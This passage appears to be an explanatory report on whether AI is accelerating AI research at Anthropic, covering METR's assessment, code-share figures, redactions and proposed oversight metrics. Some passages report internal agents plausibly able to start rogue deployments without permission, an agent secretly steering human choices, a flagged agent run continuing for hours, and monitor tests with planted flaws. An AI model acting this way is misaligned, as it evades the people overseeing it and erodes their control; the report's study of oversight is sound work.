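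The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable but uncertain. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the middle link the most uncertain and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI developers could provide much better evidence about the loop by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running agents than by publishing another figure for the share of code written by AI.

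Acceleration could also begin and then fade. Agents are best at improving things they can measure, such as the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, it can become at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law also limits the gains. If two steps of training each use half the computing power and agents cut one of them to a hundredth of what it used, training still needs about half the original computing power.

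Money could keep the loop going for longer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, whose model Cunningham and colleagues build on, adds a second loop in which higher output pays for more research. For a single company, a better AI model brings in revenue, which buys more chips. Code for products that win customers could therefore speed up research, though more slowly than code that directly improves the next AI model.

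### Code shares in forecasts

Chan and colleagues begin *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by stating that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. As evidence that AI research is rapidly becoming automated, they cite the rise in the share of Anthropic's code written by AI to more than 80%.

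Their estimate of how fast an explosion could go is based on the return to research effort, not the code share. This return is closely related to the first link in the table above. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

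The share of code written by AI supports only the premise that full automation may be near, and only weakly, because it doesn't measure who makes the research decisions. The paper's better evidence for that premise is the length and difficulty of the research tasks that AI now completes. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, the paper also acknowledges that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but it says newer systems are probably approaching that level.

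Forecasts of when this might happen depend heavily on the estimate of how much faster AI makes researchers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd compares the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI research might become automated, told him its estimate was similar to Greenblatt's. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would make overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. With default settings, the group's model took about two more years from that point to reach a rapid takeoff. If the fourfold figure is right, he writes, an intelligence explosion could come much sooner.

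One way to check such forecasts is to see whether models are improving faster than before. In the spring of 2026, the answer depended on the scale used. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months. When the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, the model fell on the existing trend. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both results came from the same underlying scores, so they weren't independent measurements.

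## Assessments and tests by outsiders

When people argued in the spring about whether Mythos Preview marked an acceleration, those outside Anthropic had only the scores the company had published. METR's researchers later worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment to date.

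METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Some of the people who reached this conclusion had earlier argued for caution. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the four contributors, had co-written the paper that found Anthropic's research loop not yet self-sustaining. A third, Nate Rush, had objected that Kwa inferred too much from the eightfold rise in code. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15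 to 1.3 times this year. The finding is more credible because it went against what these people expected.

### What METR could examine

Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and spending on running agents, and records of how efficiently its models learned. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. It interviewed about 15 key employees about topics agreed in advance, with the most sensitive ones excluded. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

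Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also meant that METR's data and some of its analysis came from the company it was assessing.

METR did not confirm that Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code. It had figures for lines of code and pull requests for the whole company and for some research teams. But its published list of data doesn't mention Claude's share of that code, and none of its main findings is about that share. If Anthropic's figure for the share were wrong, that wouldn't undermine the doubling, because METR's published case for the doubling depends mainly on how well the models perform.

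### From benchmark scores to a doubling

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

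METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models, including unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The later models make that argument much harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

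A single year of scores is a short period for estimating a lasting change in pace. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Agents that help with research also do best on these tasks, as the ports and speed-ups at Anthropic showed. Progress could therefore have doubled on the index but risen much less in skills such as judging a design.

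Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about two.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI. Several other explanations are still possible. Anthropic has hired thousands of people since the end of 2024, and it may have had more computing power for experiments or better training data. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

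### AI's part in the speed-up

Infobae reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called this number very uncertain too. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without the extra help. AI then made progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), rather than twice as fast. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives the following results.

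| Pace in October 2026 (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) | Pace without the added help from AI | Speed-up from the added help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

These figures measure only the help AI has added since the earlier period, when Anthropic's staff were already using Claude. They reported that AI let them get 20% more done in mid-2024 and 50% more in August 2025. Under Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour, those gains made progress 11% to 25% faster. Including this earlier speedup raises AI's total effect in the middle row to between 1.8 and 2.1.

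Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is met if AI has doubled the pace, and this range includes values above and below that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment, read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but small changes to uncertain numbers would reverse it.

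Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff with access to the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express calls the 12 an average, while Infobae describes it as a maximum. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

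METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May. It has also surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026. They reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, which METR thought might be too high. Anthropic's staff have better models and work in a field where AI is especially useful, so their true gain could well be larger. But if researchers were 12 times as productive, progress would be nearly four times as fast with the same computing power, according to Greenblatt's formula, which is above the top of METR's range. Under the same formula, a speed-up of 1.67 times implies a labour uplift of about 2.5 times, which happens to match Kwa's central estimate for the spring.

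METR's result also suggests that code volume is only loosely connected to the speed of research. In the third quarter, code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, while the models were improving perhaps twice as fast as before. Some of the code was for products, and some will affect only later models, but few other comparisons show the loose connection as clearly.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, rather than by working entirely on its own. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the research Anthropic measured. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

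METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration, including limits on algorithms, computing power and data. It found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. The question about computing power raised by the economic models therefore remains open. A bottleneck may also stay hidden until agents remove the delays that currently mask it.

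### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR was able to share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

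The public version of the report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR on much of the evidence about causes and bottlenecks. The full evidence wouldn't necessarily settle those questions, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the complete report.

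Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment. The check would have helped show whether safety work was keeping up with advances in capability. If AI doubles how fast models become more capable, a safety team with the same share of computing power may still fall behind, and one with a shrinking share almost certainly will.

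METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, though companies including Anthropic give it free access to models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it invited METR, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. But not all of METR's findings were convenient for the company.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

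In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR could compare this statement with a private version of the report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

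Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate. But the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, and the public version was more definite than the company's internal conclusion. The same could happen with any figure a developer reports about itself, including the share of its code written by AI, if outsiders never see the private version.

### Anthropic's reply

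Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He also stressed METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

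McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, worsening the risks that concern METR. He promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands against its own policy.

His second reason is serious because a public account of which uses of AI help most would be useful to any competitor. But it doesn't explain why a regulator or a second outside group couldn't see the evidence in confidence. It also applies much less to totals that reveal no methods, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety.

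### Agents inside several companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 after it worked with AI developers, covered several companies' internal use of agents in February and March. Pistillo and colleagues cite that report, Anthropic's June essay and another source for their statement that AI writes most of the research code at frontier AI companies.

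METR's report is useful because most executives' claims don't distinguish research code from product code. Someone who doubts the figures for Claude Code's user interface could still accept that agents write much of the code for experiments. But "most" in the report may mean 55% or 95%, and METR worked with the companies as partners, so the report doesn't replace an independent count.

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their company's permission. Agents that write and run research code already have much of the access they would need to do this. Pistillo and colleagues cite the report, among other sources, for the claim that agents help produce the data and environments that developers use to test models, and help analyse the results. At a company that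 uses agents this way, AI may write an experiment, the test of whether it worked and the summary that a researcher reads.

### Engineering without acceptable research

Kirgis and colleagues separated coding from research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by having agents do both. They gave the agents research questions whose answers nobody had yet published, so the agents couldn't repeat a finding from their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results.

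AI wrote effectively 100% of the code in these projects, but the people who knew the questions best didn't think the research was good enough. This clearly shows that a model can write all the code for a research project without doing the research well. But the study covers only two cases, and its judges had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them hard to please. Reviewers who didn't know which work came from people would provide a fairer test. The agents were also older than the unreleased models METR saw in the autumn.

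*TasteVal*, a test from October 2026, covers only an earlier step, choosing which experiments to run. It compares models' choices with experts' choices, so programming speed does not help a model. This comes closer to the decisions researchers at OpenAI say they still make better than AI. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, though, because experts sometimes choose badly, and a model that chose better than they did could appear to be wrong. Running both sets of experiments would be a better test, but it would cost far more and might take months.

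Both kinds of test are suited to finding out which parts of research still depend on people, and whether that changes with each new model. Neither measures how fast a company progresses, since a researcher who rejects half of an agent's experiments may still get more done with the agent than without it.

### What outsiders would have developers report

Outsiders can run tests like these without a developer's cooperation, but they can't see how its staff and agents divide the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics to fill this gap. They argue that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and don't show how well models perform in an actual company. There is even less data on the consequences, such as whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams or how often its errors get past human reviewers.

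The metrics they recommend to companies don't include the AI code share. Three are fairly easy to collect from accounts and staff records: the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to labour. A company that spent $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing would have a capital share of 75%. The share would rise if agents took over work from people, but also if the company bought more chips for a bigger training run. Knowing how much computing power went to running agents would help distinguish the two causes.

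How researchers divide their time would take somewhat more effort to track, but it might be the most useful measure for interpreting code figures. A company where people spend 5% of their time on code is in a very different position from one where they spend 50%, even if AI writes 95% of the lines at both.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track oversight. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow the gap by freeing people to check results, or widen it by producing more than they can check. Their suggested measures include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, lists of what agents are allowed to do, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people in charge of them.

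They think no single metric is enough, and that some trends are more worrying together. It would be more concerning, for example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI-generated research. They accept that some figures are too sensitive to publish, and suggest that governments collect these confidentially and perhaps release industry-wide totals.

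Pistillo and colleagues, writing eight months later, focus on review and decisions because they believe agents already do nearly all the execution. They object that the share of code written by AI measures quantity rather than quality and is already close to its maximum. They want developers to report on the following instead.

| Question | Proposed measure |
| --- | --- |
| Do people catch what automated monitors miss? | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both |
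| How fast do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to a flag, to a human review and to a fix |
| Who does the research? | Automation level for each type of task, with a warning where AI leads a whole line of research |
| What can agents do without permission? | Computing power they can assign to experiments, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Which decisions stay with people? | A list of reserved decisions, and any case in which an agent made one |
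| Do people really decide? | Share of deliberately flawed proposals that they reject |

US officials test airport screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays to see how many the screeners notice. A similar test for code reviewers might use a planted flaw, such as a change that adds a hidden way into the system. Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of this kind for the people who review agents' activity at AI developers. They concede that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

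Response time matters because agents keep working while people investigate. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm reviewers. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week, reviewing 5,000 flags would take almost two years, although the company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

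The last row of the table addresses approval that is only a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. A company could truthfully report that people approve every large training run even if those people nearly always accept what an agent recommends.

These measures would be a much better guide than a code share to who controls the research, but they would also be harder to collect and compare. Two companies could both report a detection rate of 90% even if one planted obvious flaws and the other subtle ones. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common standard, and independent assessors to check the results. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough, and cite the redactions in METR's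 report. A California state agency has already recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

### Why code shares are still worth publishing

The ceiling mainly affects companies that have reached it. Google's reported share, 75% in April 2026, could still rise. A low share is also more informative than a high one. If people at an AI developer still typed half of its merged code, agents could hardly be doing most of its research engineering. A share of 95% is consistent with agents doing most of that work but doesn't prove it.

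Developers can also easily measure the share of their code written by AI, and publishing it reveals little about their methods. A developer that refuses to publish its training efficiency or the results of its unreleased models can still publish how much merged code it attributes to AI. METR's experience suggests that the most informative evidence may stay private for a long time, which makes a modest public series more valuable. METR also collected data on lines of code and pull requests alongside its better evidence.

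The volume of code can also be an early signal. Anthropic's June essay maintained that the eightfold figure "indicates an acceleration", even if it overstated the productivity gain. METR's later finding gives this claim limited support, because code output began to climb steeply before outsiders could agree that the models were improving faster. However, the size of the climb was a very poor guide to the size of the speed-up.

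The figures would be more useful if developers kept one definition from year to year and reported research code separately from products. Developers could also publish how many merged lines people still write, since an AI share close to 100% barely moves. The share of merged changes that a person reviewed would help too, because the AI code share doesn't measure review. A study by He and colleagues counted this at an ordinary software company, and Anthropic, which already requires an approval for every change, should be able to do the same.
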